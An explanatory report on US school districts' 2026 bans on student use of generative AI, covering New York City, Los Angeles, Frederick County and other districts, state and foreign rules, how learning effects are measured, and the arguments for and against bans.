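# Banning generative AI in K-12 classrooms: the policies, the arguments, equity, and the evidence on learning

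## What a school AI ban is, and how learning effects are measured

On 2 September 2026, the two largest school districts in the United States barred most or all of their students from using generative AI at school. New York City announced a one-year ban for children through eighth grade, which covers nearly 600,000 students according to the NYC Mayor's Office's *Mayor Mamdani and Chancellor Samuels Put Students First* (2026). Los Angeles said the same day that it was blocking the tools on student devices in every grade, according to the Associated Press's *NYC, the nation's largest school system, bans AI for students* (2026).

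Generative AI is software that produces new text, images or other content in response to a user's request, such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini. New York City Public Schools uses nearly the same definition and applies its student restrictions only to generative AI. Schools used other learning software long before ChatGPT. Computer-assisted learning is practice software that sets exercises and gives prewritten feedback. Adaptive learning software chooses each student's next task based on how that student has done so far. Neither needs generative AI, so a ban doesn't cover either unless a vendor adds a chatbot to the product.

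### Who can impose a ban

K-12 means kindergarten through twelfth grade, roughly ages 5 to 18. A school district runs the public schools in one area. Ballotpedia's *Public school district (United States)* describes it as a special-purpose government, sometimes independent and sometimes an arm of a city or county. NCES, the federal education statistics agency, defines a regular district by its duty to provide free public education to school-age children living within its boundaries. The United States has more than 14,000 districts, and most school AI rules are local.

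A school board governs the district and normally hires a superintendent to run the schools day to day. Most boards are elected. Elected boards generally have broad powers over budgets, curriculum, purchasing and staff, according to the Center for New York City Affairs' *NYC’s Education Panel Now Flexes Its Muscles*, so a board can vote for an AI ban on its own authority. Campaigners in Chicago hoped their board would do so, and in September candidates for the board were lining up to sign a pledge for a three-year ban, as Axios reported in *AI backlash comes to the classroom* (2026).

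Superintendents and their staff can also act without a board vote. *Issue 51* (Cruickshank, 2026) describes a November rally in Seattle where parents asked the board for limits on classroom technology, including a halt to generative AI. That day the superintendent announced his own limits, including a ban on Google's AI tools, but his administrators seemed unwilling to go as far as the parents wanted. District staff also made the Los Angeles decision. The board had voted in June to restrict screen time and set up a committee on AI, but had set no specific limits on students' use of it. Dale, a reporter for LAist, reported in *LAUSD students barred from AI use* that the September announcement surprised board members in the room.

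Under New York City's unusual system of mayoral control, the mayor appoints a majority of the school board and the head of the school system (the chancellor), and sets the district's policy direction, according to Chalkbeat's *Albany budget deal gives Mamdani 2-year mayoral control extension* (2026). The state legislature has to keep renewing this power, and the current extension runs to June 2028. Educators for Excellence welcomed the extension in May in *Educators and Advocates Celebrate Mayoral Control Extension* (2026), but noted that educators had wanted four years instead of two.

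The city's board, the Panel for Educational Policy, votes on major policies and contracts. *Here's the Queens civic leader just tapped by Zohran Mamdani* (Zimmer, 2026) reports that the mayor names 13 of its 24 members. The panel has no executive role under state law, and for years it approved most of what mayors sent it. It has become less willing to do so. The Center for New York City Affairs notes that it recently blocked the chancellor's proposal for an AI-centered high school. Because the panel votes on many vendor contracts worth more than $1 million, it has some say over which AI products reach classrooms even if it never votes on a ban.

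A state legislature can overrule all of these local bodies. New York State approved a ban on students' cellphone use in schools in 2025. A New York State Senate bill, *An Act to amend the education law* (2026), would similarly keep AI out of classrooms before ninth grade, with exceptions for diagnosis and for some teaching of students with disabilities. It is worded much more broadly than the New York City rule. It defines AI to include "any machine-based system that makes decisions based on algorithms", which on a plain reading covers adaptive learning software and perhaps spell-checkers.

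Most state lawmaking supports or regulates AI in classrooms rather than banning it. By June 2026, FutureEd's *Legislative Tracker* (2026) counted 71 bills on AI in classroom instruction across 27 states, 11 of them enacted. It describes seven of the enacted laws, which deal with AI courses, district policies, state guidance and pilot programs, and none of the seven is a ban. Oklahoma's comes closest, since it protects parents' right to opt their children out of AI tools that students use, without academic penalty.

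### Four things people call a ban

News reports use "ban" for at least four measures: blocking a website, forbidding students to use AI, switching off AI features in other software, and declaring a moratorium. A district can adopt one without the others, and the measures fail in different ways.

Blocking is a technical measure. In January 2023, New York City blocked a single product, ChatGPT, on district devices and networks (Mills Rodrigo, 2026, *America's Two Largest School Districts Impose AI Moratoriums*). The 2026 block in Los Angeles covers a whole category. Filtering software called Lightspeed stops students' district Chromebooks from opening any website or app it classes as an AI tool, and a comparable program covers tablets. The filter also applies when a student signs in to a district account on a personal laptop, but not when the student signs out or uses a phone. A block therefore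 most restricts students whose only computer belongs to the district. This is one way that blocking relates to the digital divide, the differences between groups in access to technology and in how well they are able to use it.

Forbidding use is a rule of conduct. It can cover homework done on a family computer, where no school filter operates, but it depends on students obeying it or teachers noticing when they don't. A district can also block AI without forbidding its use. Dale reported that the Los Angeles district blocked it on district equipment but had no mechanism or policy to stop students from using AI on personal devices for schoolwork. Before September, the district allowed students aged 13 and over to use approved tools once they had completed a course on digital citizenship and reviewed its rules on responsible use, a spokesperson told K-12 Dive.

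The hardest measure to carry out is switching off embedded AI features, meaning generative AI functions built into products that schools bought for another purpose. *AI Is Working Its Way Into Everything* (Klein, 2026) lists several, including design help in Canva and PowerPoint, translation applications, and programs that read text aloud. Google Search also puts an AI-written summary on its results page by default. A filter that allows or blocks whole websites can't easily remove one panel from a page that a class needs, so someone has to find a setting inside the product, if the vendor offers one. Los Angeles resorted to telling students not to interact with the search summaries, which students will still see.

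Experts differ on how much of this a district can manage. Victor Lee, a Stanford education professor, told Klein that turning generative AI off for entire schools is very difficult and maybe impossible, and he expects odd borderline cases that the policy's writers didn't foresee. Meg Leta Jones, who studies technology and families at Georgetown University, thinks districts can turn off the most troublesome features students encounter. These positions are compatible, because a district could remove the worst features and still miss many others.

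A moratorium is a ban with a set end date, after which the rule must be renewed, changed or dropped. A district can adopt any of the other measures as a moratorium, because the term specifies how long a ban lasts but not what it covers. New York and Los Angeles both chose moratoriums of one school year.

A ban can also cover more on paper than it does in practice. New York's rule for the lower grades covers all software with generative AI that students use, which taken literally includes a slide program with a button for making images. Lee guesses that districts announcing a ban mostly mean chatbots and tools that will write a student's essay or solve the math problem. If he is right, the number of students under a ban is a poor guide to how much software they can no longer use.

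### Who uses the tool, and what it does

The 2026 bans apply to student-facing AI, which is generative AI that students use themselves. Teachers mostly keep their access. New York City Public Schools lets staff use AI for lesson planning and operational tasks, but not for grading, monitoring behavior or deciding students' placement or promotion. When a teacher drafts a worksheet with a chatbot and prints it out, that counts as teacher use, even though students read AI-written text. If the teacher instead sets up an AI activity for students to work through on a laptop, the AI is student-facing.

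Assistive technology, meaning devices or software a student needs because of a disability, falls on both sides of this division. One example is a program that reads a page aloud to a student who can't read print. Some of these products now contain generative AI. New York exempts assistive technology included in a student's formal disability plan, and the district notes that the law requires it to supply this technology regardless of its AI policy.

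How an AI tool responds when a student is stuck probably matters more for learning than what the tool is called. An answer-giving chatbot is a general chatbot that will solve the task outright if asked, so a student can paste in an algebra problem and copy out the solution without doing any algebra. A guided tutor is an AI system set up to give hints and questions and to withhold the answer. Given the same problem, it might start with a question about what the student would do to both sides of the equation. The NYC Mayor's Office says that Edia, a math program in the city's high school pilots, coaches students step by step and prompts them to explain their reasoning.

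A general chatbot and a guided tutor can run on the same language model. Developers turn the chatbot into a tutor largely by giving it standing instructions and adding some checks on its replies, and a persistent student may still get the answer out of it. The distinction matters for interpreting the evidence because a blanket ban removes both kinds of tool, while most experiments test only one. Companion chatbots, which companies design for friendship or emotional conversation, raise separate safety concerns, and New York prohibits them in all grades.

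### How researchers measure learning

If students who use an AI tutor get better grades than students who don't, the tutor may have helped, or more motivated students may have chosen to use it. A randomized trial addresses this by assigning students, classes or schools to conditions by chance. If enough are assigned, the groups start out alike on average in motivation, family income and everything else, including things nobody thought to measure, so researchers can attribute later differences to the condition. Trials in ordinary schools often assign whole classes or schools because students who sit together share tools and tips. This makes the results less precise, because students in the same school resemble each other. Assigning twenty schools of 200 students each provides much less information than assigning 4,000 students individually.

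To measure what a student has learned, researchers give an unassisted test, meaning one taken without AI. Students often hand in better essays when they use a chatbot, but those essays reflect the combined work of student and chatbot. A tool can improve practice work while leaving the unassisted score unchanged or even lowering it. The timing of the test also matters, because a test given the same afternoon can measure knowledge that students will have forgotten within a month.

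Many students in a trial never use the program they are assigned. In two randomized trials of AI tutoring, 40 to 47 percent of students never used the AI platform, and those who did averaged two to five minutes a week, according to Stanford SCALE's *Schools Ban AI For Students While Teachers Get It Free*. Studying only the users would undo the randomization, because keen students are more likely to use the program. Researchers therefore usually report an intention-to-treat effect, the average effect of being assigned a program, which includes students who hardly or never used it.

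Suppose that 55 of every 100 students assigned a tutor use it and gain 20 points each, while the other 45 gain nothing. The intention-to-treat effect is 0.55 × 20, or 11 points. Dividing 11 by 0.55 recovers the 20-point gain among users, provided that the offer did nothing for the students who ignored it. A district deciding whether to buy the tutor should care more about the 11-point effect, since it can supply software but can't make students use it. The 20-point effect shows how well the tutor works for students who use it. Likewise, the average effect of putting students under a ban has to include those who keep using AI at home.

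Tests have different scales, so researchers convert gains into standard deviations. The standard deviation (SD) is a unit based on how widely students' scores are spread. On a test where scores follow the bell-shaped normal curve, about two thirds of students fall within one SD of the average. The effect is

effect in SD = (average score with the program − average score without it) ÷ SD of scores.

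If the SD is 100 points, a gain of 15 points is an effect of 0.15 SD. The normal curve is then used to convert that effect into a percentile, the share of students in the comparison group who score lower. The table shows where three students would rank among classmates who did not get the program, assuming the program raises every student's score by the same amount.

| Effect | Student starting at the 10th percentile | Median student (50th) | Student starting at the 90th percentile |
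|---|---|---|---|
| 0.07 SD | 11th | 53rd | 91st |
| 0.15 SD | 13th | 56th | 92nd |
| 0.36 SD | 18th | 64th | 95th |

In a group of 100 students, a gain of 0.07 SD moves the median student past about three others, and a gain of 0.36 SD past about fourteen. Students near the top or bottom pass fewer, because fewer people have scores close to theirs. These figures assume that every student gains the same amount, but an average gain of 0.15 SD could also come from a large benefit to a few students and none to the rest.

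The SD also depends on who takes the test. A 5-point gain is 0.5 SD in a group whose scores have an SD of 10, but 0.25 SD in a more varied group with an SD of 20, even though the students learned the same amount.

Effects are usually larger on a test that researchers write for their own study than on a standardized test, an exam with fixed content and scoring that many schools give under the same conditions. For example, if a tutor teaches fractions for three weeks, the study's own test might have twenty questions, all on fractions and perhaps in the format the tutor used for practice. A state math exam might have forty questions, four of them on fractions. A student who has improved only at fractions can gain on every question of the study's test but on only a tenth of the state exam. Results from the two kinds of test should therefore not be ranked together. A program with an effect of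 0.15 SD on a state exam may well have taught its students more than one with an effect of 0.36 SD on its researchers' own test.

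## What the bans say, from the 2022 blocks to the 2026 moratoriums

With their September 2026 moratoriums, New York and Los Angeles cut students off from generative AI for the second time. Both had blocked ChatGPT soon after OpenAI released it in November 2022, then began to reconsider within a year.

### The first wave

Los Angeles banned ChatGPT in December 2022 and New York blocked it in January 2023. Seattle, Baltimore and Oakland were among the districts that followed, according to Mills Rodrigo. Los Angeles said its block would protect academic honesty while it weighed the risks and benefits. New York's spokesperson cited harm to student learning and doubts about the safety and accuracy of the chatbot's answers. Noelle Ellerson Ng of the School Superintendents Association later attributed New York's decision to fears about cheating. She told News From The States that districts were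 now trying to avoid such knee-jerk policies.

New York's block lasted about four months. In May 2023, then-chancellor David Banks said the district would embrace the technology's potential, arguing that students would need to understand it when they entered the workforce. Klein (2026) reports in *New York, Los Angeles Restrict Student AI Use. Will Other Districts Follow?* that the district then set up an AI policy office. Los Angeles moved more slowly. Its superintendent, Alberto Carvalho, said in August 2023 that he was considering a more permissive policy, and in March 2024 the district launched its own AI-assisted learning platform, Ed.

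The early blocks were simple because a district only had to add ChatGPT's address to its filter. By 2026 vendors had built generative AI into dozens of products that schools already used, so a district that wanted to keep students away from it also had to decide what to do about reading programs and search engines.

### How New York dropped its traffic-light draft

For almost three years after the reversal, New York had no detailed citywide rule on AI, and some schools wrote their own. On 24 March 2026 the district published a draft and invited comments until 8 May. The draft centered on a "traffic light" that sorted uses of AI by risk (New York City Department of Education, 2026).

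Red marked forbidden uses, which Fordham (2026), in *New guidance released on what AI can and can not do*, lists: grading, discipline, counseling, monitoring behavior, and decisions about special education, promotion or graduation. Green covered approved uses such as translation, and the draft encouraged teachers to "explore" AI for planning lessons and drafting messages, according to GovTech's *NYC Schools Prohibit AI for Grading, Discipline, IEPs*. Yellow meant proceed with caution and covered almost all student use, which left the decision to each of the city's 78,000 teachers. The draft also left open whether students could use AI for homework or use personal chatbot accounts alongside district-approved tools, according to Brooklyn Eagle's *NYC releases guidelines for AI in schools*.

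The chancellor, Kamar Samuels, defended the draft by saying, "The reality is our young people are using AI" (Gould, 2026, *NYC schools get AI guidance using red light green light model*).

Opposition began before the draft appeared. The AI Moratorium Coalition, made up of parent, teacher and student groups, formed in the fall of 2025 to press for a two-year halt to AI in classrooms. On 16 April, campaigners rallied at City Hall and delivered nearly 2,000 signatures on a petition for a two-year moratorium, according to Class Size Matters' *Parents, Teachers, Students and Advocates Rally at City Hall* (2026). A plan for the city's first AI-focused high school, in Lower Manhattan, added to the dispute. Two nights before the rally, dozens of students and parents filled a public hearing on the school, some to support it and some to oppose it, the New York Daily News (2026) reported.

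Samuels conceded on 26 May that "we missed the mark" with the draft (Chalkbeat, *NYC Chancellor Kamar Samuels pledges stronger AI guardrails*, 2026). He also called AI the "most invasive technology that we've seen" and suggested that tighter limits were coming for the youngest children (Chalkbeat, *Kamar Samuels AI evolution*). Pressure grew the next day, when Randi Weingarten, president of the 1.8 million-member American Federation of Teachers, called for schools to roll back much of students' AI use. Less than a year earlier, the union had wanted a "seat at the table" with AI developers (Sparks, *Teachers' Union's AI Plan Seeks 'Big Tech Tax,' Elementary Screen Bans*, 2026).

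In a letter of 9 June published by Class Size Matters (2026), the campaigners urged the mayor and chancellor to pause generative AI immediately. They said that thousands had signed the two-year petition, and cited an open letter from Fairplay, a children's advocacy group, in which more than 200 organizations and experts called for a five-year national moratorium. According to a report carried by ArcaMax, City Council members wrote separately that the draft offered no measures against AI's risks to learning and mental health, and the Council scheduled an oversight hearing for 24 June. By then Samuels had paused his plans for the AI-focused high school.

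More than half of the Council's members had signed on to a moratorium by early July, when Samuels emailed schools asking them to stop buying software until the AI guidance was final. A spokesperson said the pause would allow proper checks on safety and privacy, according to Chalkbeat's *Kamar Samuels asks NYC schools to pause software purchases* (2026). The city announced the new rule on 2 September.

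Hidalgo (2026), in *NYC's DOE AI Ban?*, an analysis for the civic technology group BetaNYC, credits organized parents with forcing the change and asserts that the March draft "restricted nothing". The timeline supports the point about parents, though the Council and the teachers' union were also pushing for change. The second claim goes too far, because the draft's red list already barred staff from using AI to grade or discipline students. In September the city kept that list largely intact but replaced the yellow category for students with a prohibition in the lower grades and a short list of approved uses in high school.

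### What New York's rule says

In the 2026–27 school year, New York City's public schools may not use software with student-facing generative AI from 2-K, the city's program for two-year-olds, through eighth grade. New York City Public Schools says the rule is meant to protect the human interaction and hands-on learning that suit young children.

City officials said they would switch off the generative AI features of roughly 38 products on school-issued devices and drop any product whose AI they could not disconnect. The affected products include Amira, which listens to children read aloud and coaches them, and products from the publisher HMH. Klein reported that some parents complained the city had not named the other affected programs.

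High school students get limited access. All must complete two 45-minute lessons on how AI works, data privacy, bias, and proper uses at school. Students in career and technical courses take a longer AI course and may use AI tools that the work requires, under a teacher's supervision. Hidalgo notes that companion chatbots and general chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude stay blocked in every grade.

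Beyond that, the city approved five pilot programs. The NYC Mayor's Office and the school district describe them as follows.

| Pilot | What students do with it | Time per student |
|---|---|---|
| Quill | Close reading and use of evidence in English classes | Up to 15 minutes a week |
| Edia | Math practice with step-by-step coaching | 20 minutes a week, never as homework |
| Brisk Teaching | Practice on texts or videos the teacher has chosen | 10 to 20 minutes, once or twice a week |
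| Playlab | Work with AI applications built for one assignment, and check their output for bias | 45 minutes a week, for two assignments a term |
| Intel AI-Ready Schools | Semester-long projects on community problems | One class period a week |

The city caps the pilots at 50,000 students in general education classes and five classes per school, and no student may join more than one. The lower-grade ban covers about 600,000 students, or two thirds of the system, which leaves roughly 300,000 in high school. The pilots can reach about one in six of them. A student who used Edia for the full 20 minutes a week would spend 12 hours with it over 36 school weeks. Under the rule, most high school students outside the pilots get 90 minutes of lessons about AI but no AI tool to use.

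Any high school may apply for any pilot, and the district reviews applications case by case. Its central software review checks data privacy and security but not yet instructional effectiveness, bias or effects on equity, which the district has promised to add. The Mayor's Office went further in its announcement, promising to examine all technology in the school system and bar whatever is not "mission-critical to learning".

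Teachers may still use AI for planning if the tool has passed the privacy review, but not for grading or making decisions about students. Only qualified staff may provide counseling or help in a crisis. Samuels said the rules for teachers had not changed since March. The ban on student use also applies to outside organizations that teach in school buildings during school hours. After-school programs will get separate guidance. There are exceptions for assistive technology and other tools that students with disabilities and English learners need.

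New York announced separate screen-time rules at the same time as its AI rule. Children through second grade get no individual screen time. The district recommends no more than 30 minutes a day for grades 3 to 5 and 45 minutes for grades 6 to 8, but the AI ban in the same grades is mandatory. Kelly Clancy, founder of Parents for AI Caution in Educational Spaces, called the screen-time limits "easily ignored recommendations".

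A new Technology in Schools Coalition of students, parents, educators, officials and outside experts will advise on what comes next and is due to report in April 2027. Its members include Julie Samuels, who heads the industry group Tech:NYC and wants high school students to get more than an hour of AI a week, and Robert Carroll, a state legislator who has introduced a bill similar to the city's ban. The AI Moratorium Coalition welcomed the rule as a step in the right direction but objected to the pilots, the light limits on staff use and the lack of measures for judging the tools.

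### Los Angeles

The Los Angeles moratorium covers an estimated 378,000 students in every grade. It became public almost by accident on 2 September, when the chief academic officer and the head of technology told the first meeting of the school board's new AI committee that students could no longer access generative AI on district devices. Blume (2026), in *LAUSD Adopts Moratorium on Student AI Use*, reports that senior administrators imposed the ban in the spirit of the board's unanimous June vote on screen time.

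Kelly Gonez, who chairs the committee, had thought that last year's looser policy for students aged 13 and over was still in force. Her colleague Nick Melvoin did not object to the ban but was uncomfortable that it "didn't really come from the board". Parents from Schools Beyond Screens had come to demand a moratorium and learned that one was already in place. Dale described them rewriting their speeches at the podium to say thank you instead.

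Pia Sadaqatmal, the chief academic officer, attributed the moratorium to caution about "an emerging technology". Teachers may still use AI on district devices. The moratorium mostly doesn't cover students' own devices, although staff can track AI use on them when students sign in to a district account.

The end date is less firm than New York's. Staff told the board that AI would be unavailable until further notice, while a spokesperson told K-12 Dive that the restriction applied to the 2026–27 school year. The committee has meetings scheduled through 7 April 2027 and will send the board its recommendations by the end of the school year. The board has never voted on the ban, so receiving the recommendations would be its first chance to decide whether it wants one.

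### Frederick County, Maryland

Frederick County's board did vote, and it went further than its staff had advised. At the start of the school year, the district had let middle and high school students use Google's Gemini with a teacher's permission and had blocked other AI platforms on school devices. Scott Murphy, the director of curriculum, said Gemini was the only tool evaluated that met the state's safety and privacy standards, according to TechSpot's *School district makes dramatic U-turn on AI, banning it across all grades* (2026). Board members objected that parents had received no warning and that teachers could not turn Gemini off on students' devices.

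In September the board narrowed its choices to a ban through fifth grade, which the district's leadership recommended, or one through eighth grade. An editorial reprinted in the Williamsport Sun-Gazette's *What other newspapers are saying* (2026) describes how the plan changed during the board's 7 October meeting. A board member, Chad King Wilson Sr., moved to ban AI through eighth grade. Four teachers from one of the county's high schools and a former student member of the board then spoke in favor of a full ban. When the current student member, Thora Mintz, said she would prefer a full ban too, other members agreed, and the board president said he would support nothing less. Wilson then replaced his motion with one covering every grade.

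Rajaee (2026) reported in *Frederick County School Board votes to ban AI use* that the new motion passed 6–1. Rae Gallagher, who voted against it, said that the district already had guardrails around Gemini, that AI could be a useful study aid, and that a ban in high school might leave students less prepared for college.

Frederick's ban has broad exceptions. Students may use AI when a lesson on AI literacy needs it, when a course or extracurricular activity requires it, or when the superintendent or a designee approves. TechSpot also lists accommodations for students with disabilities. A high school could keep using a good deal of AI by making it a course requirement, and the superintendent, whose leadership team wanted the ban to stop at fifth grade, can allow still more. New York limits high school students to a fixed list of AI programs and sets time limits. Frederick doesn't cap its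 exceptions, so its high school students could end up using AI more than New York's if administrators grant exceptions freely.

| | New York City | Los Angeles | Frederick County |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grades | Banned from 2-K through grade 8; limited use in grades 9–12 | All grades | Pre-K through grade 12 |
| Devices | Software schools use with students; AI features off on school-issued devices | District devices, and district accounts on personal devices | A rule on student use; district devices already blocked most AI platforms |
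| Embedded AI features | Switched off in roughly 38 products, or the product dropped | Filter blocks AI sites and apps; search summaries still appear | No separate rule announced |
| Teacher use | Planning and operations allowed; grading and decisions about students barred | Allowed on district devices | Outside the ban, which covers students |
| Exemptions | Assistive technology, other tools needed by students with disabilities and English learners, career courses, five pilots | None in the September announcement | AI literacy lessons, course requirements, disability accommodations, superintendent's approval |
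| End date | End of the 2026–27 school year | End of the 2026–27 school year, pending board recommendations | None announced |

Only New York and Los Angeles have moratoriums in the strict sense. Frederick's ban will stand until the board votes to change it.

### Other districts up to December 2026

Fairfax County, Virginia, acted before either of the big cities. On 16 July, its school board barred elementary students from using generative AI, after months of argument that began partly with the district's pilot of a version of ChatGPT for teachers. The original motion would also have banned it in secondary schools, but the board settled on guardrails there. Some members said they wanted to keep projects like a student-built app that analyzes bias in news stories.

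The Fairfax board had trouble defining what it was banning. Its chair, Robyn Lady, said she could accept a ban through eighth grade but asked how anyone would turn off spell check for a child writing in Word. Melanie Meren, another member, saw no difference between a chatbot and the AI in Canva or Adobe, because both let students "take the easy way out". In response, the board ordered an inventory of the generative AI tools on district laptops and tablets by 14 January 2027, according to FFXnow's *Fairfax County School Board approves restrictions on generative AI, digital devices* (2026). It also barred students from using personal laptops and tablets for schoolwork during the school day, a gap that Los Angeles has left open. Six Fairfax schools will try a filter that allows only approved sites, which blocks new AI products automatically, whereas a list of banned sites would need updating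 for each one.

Smaller districts in parts of Colorado, Kansas, Minnesota, Texas and Washington have also blocked or limited ChatGPT and similar tools, though some let students use approved platforms while a teacher supervises (Sequeira 2026, *The largest US school districts restrict student AI use*). In Chicago, about half of the candidates in November's school board election had signed the pledge for a three-year moratorium by early September. Seattle, which had blocked ChatGPT in the first wave, returned to restriction with its November ban on Google's AI tools.

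Maryland has become the most active state in these disputes. In Anne Arundel County, parents and teachers pressed the board in October to tighten a draft policy under which the district would set conditions and limits on student use. One parent asked, "Why are we rushing to embrace AI blindly?" (Calefati, 2026, *Anne Arundel parents, teachers urge school board to restrict AI*). The superintendent, Mark Bedell, had promised to hear from families before he recommended anything, and he then organized community meetings. The parents who came were divided (Calefati, 2026, *Ban it or embrace it?*).

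Baltimore County, a separate district from the city of Baltimore, did not announce a general ban. In November it began phasing out Amira, one of the products New York had singled out, as parents called for less screen time. The program had once been credited with raising test scores there, according to Griffith (2026), in *Baltimore County schools phase out AI reading bot*.

At the start of December, Baltimore parents and teachers belonging to Schools Beyond Screens were campaigning to change the district's technology policy (Lora, 2026, *Baltimore parents, teachers join national push to ban AI in schools*). Baltimore had blocked ChatGPT in the first wave, so a new ban would be its second, as it was for New York and Los Angeles. Schools Beyond Screens began in Los Angeles, and its Washington, DC, chapter is collecting signatures for a moratorium across the capital and its Maryland and Virginia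 suburbs.

Other large districts are still expanding their use of AI. Houston has given students and teachers ChatGPT Edu, the chatbot's education version, and has turned nine campuses into "Future 2" schools meant to prepare students for an AI-enabled world. Up to 100 of its schools may adopt the model by July 2031, according to Tech Policy Press' *In the US, Caution Rules on AI Ahead of K12 School Year*.

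### State and federal rules

State legislatures have mostly required districts to have a policy but let them decide its content. In March 2026, MultiState (2026), a firm that tracks legislation, counted 134 bills on AI in education in 31 states. FutureEd's June count was lower, at 71, because it included only bills about classroom instruction. New laws in Idaho, Maryland, Oklahoma and Virginia direct state education departments to issue guidance, which districts must use in writing their own policies. Another 35 states had already published recommendations, according to Ballotpedia's *Hall Pass* (2026).

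The four laws differ in what they add. Idaho's law bars AI from replacing human teachers and sets standards for AI literacy. Oklahoma's gives districts until the 2027–28 school year to adopt a written policy listing approved and prohibited classroom uses. It also bars schools from relying mainly on AI for grading, discipline or placement, and includes the parental opt-out. Virginia's law funds trials of AI in schools, even though one of the state's largest districts has banned generative AI in its elementary grades.

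Maryland's Senate Bill 720, which took effect on 1 June, requires every district to adopt an AI policy and appoint an AI coordinator, and it promotes AI literacy and teacher training. The policies were due in September, according to Conduit Street's *Deadline for AI Policies in Local Schools Approaches in Maryland* (2026). The deadline helps explain why so many Maryland boards were arguing about AI at the same time. The legislature wrote the law to help schools use AI, but the law also made every board take up the question around the time New York and Los Angeles announced their bans.

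State officials gave boards wide discretion. In *Maryland school districts face fall deadline to set AI policies*, Nachman (2026) reports that Richard Kincaid, the assistant state superintendent who oversaw the guidance, said it emphasized safety and using AI to enhance learning without depending on it. He later compared the guidelines to guardrails on "whichever road they want to drive on", according to WBOC. Wicomico County, on Maryland's Eastern Shore, took a different approach from Frederick. Its draft policy encourages ethical use, and one of its senior officials said banning AI "would probably be impossible".

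The same law set up a statewide study group, the Maryland AI Education Collaborative, which will make its first annual report in December 2027, according to Maryland State Archives' *Maryland AI Education Collaborative on Artificial Intelligence in K-12 Education*. Districts therefore had to write their policies more than a year before that report.

Several states require schools to teach about AI. Alabama will require students to take a computer science course that covers AI before they graduate from high school, and Utah requires a digital skills course with AI literacy in grade 7 or 8. Utah also passed a law in 2026 that stops schools from using AI to grade work or make high-stakes decisions about students and limits screen time in the early grades. Klein observed that the law aligned Utah's Republican legislature with New York's democratic socialist mayor.

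Like the State Senate bill, New York's Assembly bill A.9190 would bar most classroom AI below ninth grade. It would let staff use AI for planning and administration. MultiState listed it as introduced in March, and FutureEd still treated it as a proposal in June. The bill would turn something like the city's one-year rule into state law for the lower grades, but the city would still decide its own limits for high school students. South Carolina legislators have proposed a middle course that would require schools to get parents' written consent before children use AI.

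No federal rule on classroom AI prevents a district from banning it, though the Trump administration favors its use. In 2025, President Trump signed an executive order calling for AI throughout K-12 education and for training teachers to use it, and the US Department of Education made AI a priority for its grants. But in May 2026, the Office of the Surgeon General recommended that schools limit screen time. In an August letter, the Education Department warned against confusing educational technology with consumer technology, but it called limits on school devices a local decision.

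### Rules in other countries

Some national governments make decisions about AI in schools that the United States leaves mostly to local districts. China's Ministry of Education issued guidelines in May 2025 that bar primary school pupils from using open-ended content generation on their own, though their teachers may use AI to support lessons. Lower secondary students may explore how AI produces its answers, and upper secondary students may use it in inquiry projects. Like New York's rules, China's loosen with age, but China also has a national plan to teach every pupil about AI. Estonia's AI Leap program, a partnership between the state and private companies, began in September 2025 by offering AI tools to about 20,000 students in grades 10 and 11 and training to their teachers. In those grades, New York provides two 45-minute lessons and limited pilots, and Los Angeles blocks AI tools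 altogether.

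## The arguments for and against a ban

Supporters and opponents of bans disagree partly about facts, such as whether students learn less when they use a chatbot, and partly about values, such as how much risk a school may take with its students. Most of their arguments depend on both, so research can inform the debate but can't settle it alone.

### Learning takes effort

At the September announcement, Chancellor Samuels said that children learn best when they wrestle with hard problems, get them wrong and try again. That struggle "isn't a flaw in the system — it is learning", he said, according to the NYC Mayor's Office's *Mayor Mamdani Holds Press Conference To Make Education Announcement With Chancellor Samuels* (2026). He gave the examples of a first grader sounding out a word and an eighth grader finding *x*. His argument runs roughly as follows:

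1. Students learn by doing difficult mental work themselves. (Empirical)
2. Generative AI lets students skip that work, and many of them will. (Empirical)
3. Schools should care more about what students learn than about how easily they finish an assignment. (Value)
4. So schools should keep generative AI away from students.

Hardly anyone disputes that learning should come first, and psychologists have decades of evidence that effort helps people learn. In 1994, Robert Bjork coined the term "desirable difficulties" for conditions that make people perform worse during practice but remember more later. Henry Roediger and Jeffrey Karpicke tested one of these conditions in *Test-Enhanced Learning* (2006). College students read two short passages, then reread one and wrote down what they could remember of the other. Students tested five minutes later recalled 81 percent of the passage they had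 reread and 75 percent of the one they had practiced recalling. Those tested after a week recalled 42 percent of the reread passage and 56 percent of the other.

In a second experiment, students who only reread a passage were more confident of remembering it than students who practiced recall, but they remembered less. If reading a chatbot's explanation works like rereading, students may not notice that they are learning less. Jo Anne Simon, a state legislator, watched teenagers try out New York's pilot programs. She said the teenagers wanted to think critically, not have AI give them the answer, but that young people "don't necessarily know the difference".

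The claim that AI lets students skip the work draws on research into cognitive offloading, which means using something outside the head, such as a shopping list, to reduce the mental effort a task takes. *Cognitive Offloading* (Risko and Gilbert, 2016) reviews that research. Offloading can weaken memory. *Google Effects on Memory* (Sparrow et al., 2011) found that people who typed trivia into a computer remembered less if they believed the computer would save it than if they expected it to be erased. Offloading can also help. *Saving-Enhanced Memory* (Storm and Stone, 2015) found that people remembered a new list of words better if they had first saved the previous one. Offloading therefore harms learning mainly when students hand over what they are supposed to learn, so a calculator does much more harm in a lesson on multiplication than in a physics lesson.

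The usual reply is that this argument applies to some AI tools and not others. A chatbot that writes the whole essay removes the effort, but a tutor that answers a question with another question may preserve it. Supporters of bans also tend to leave out that, in Bjork's theory, a difficulty is desirable only if the student knows enough to overcome it. A child who has been stuck on one equation for half an hour may just need a hint. Samuels partly concedes this in *A Note from Chancellor Samuels*, defending New York's high school pilots on the grounds that they give students working independently a kind of support "that a worksheet cannot provide". Experiments can measure how much a student loses by practicing with a chatbot that gives answers.

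### Children need people

Mayor Mamdani based the policy on the principle that children need teachers and human connection to learn and grow. Rita Joseph, a City Council member and former teacher, said no algorithm could look a nine-year-old in the eye and say, "I believe you can do this." This argument has two empirical premises, that children learn through relationships and, less obviously, that AI takes time away from those relationships. It also has a value premise, that schools should protect contact between people even if software could teach the same material equally well.

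Some parents make a similar argument about money. Sandra Martinez Roe, a Los Angeles mother who belongs to Schools Beyond Screens, wants the district to hire more nurses, therapists and teachers' assistants instead. "We don't need AI," she said in Langreo and Prothero's *Nation’s 2nd Largest District Moves to Limit Student Screen Use* (2026). Campaigners in New York would spend the money on universal childcare or smaller classes.

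Whether AI displaces human contact depends on what students would otherwise be doing. The district says its pilots let a teacher work with one small group while the other students practice on their own. Those students wouldn't have had the teacher's attention anyway. If a district used the same software to justify larger classes, the worry about losing human contact would be well founded.

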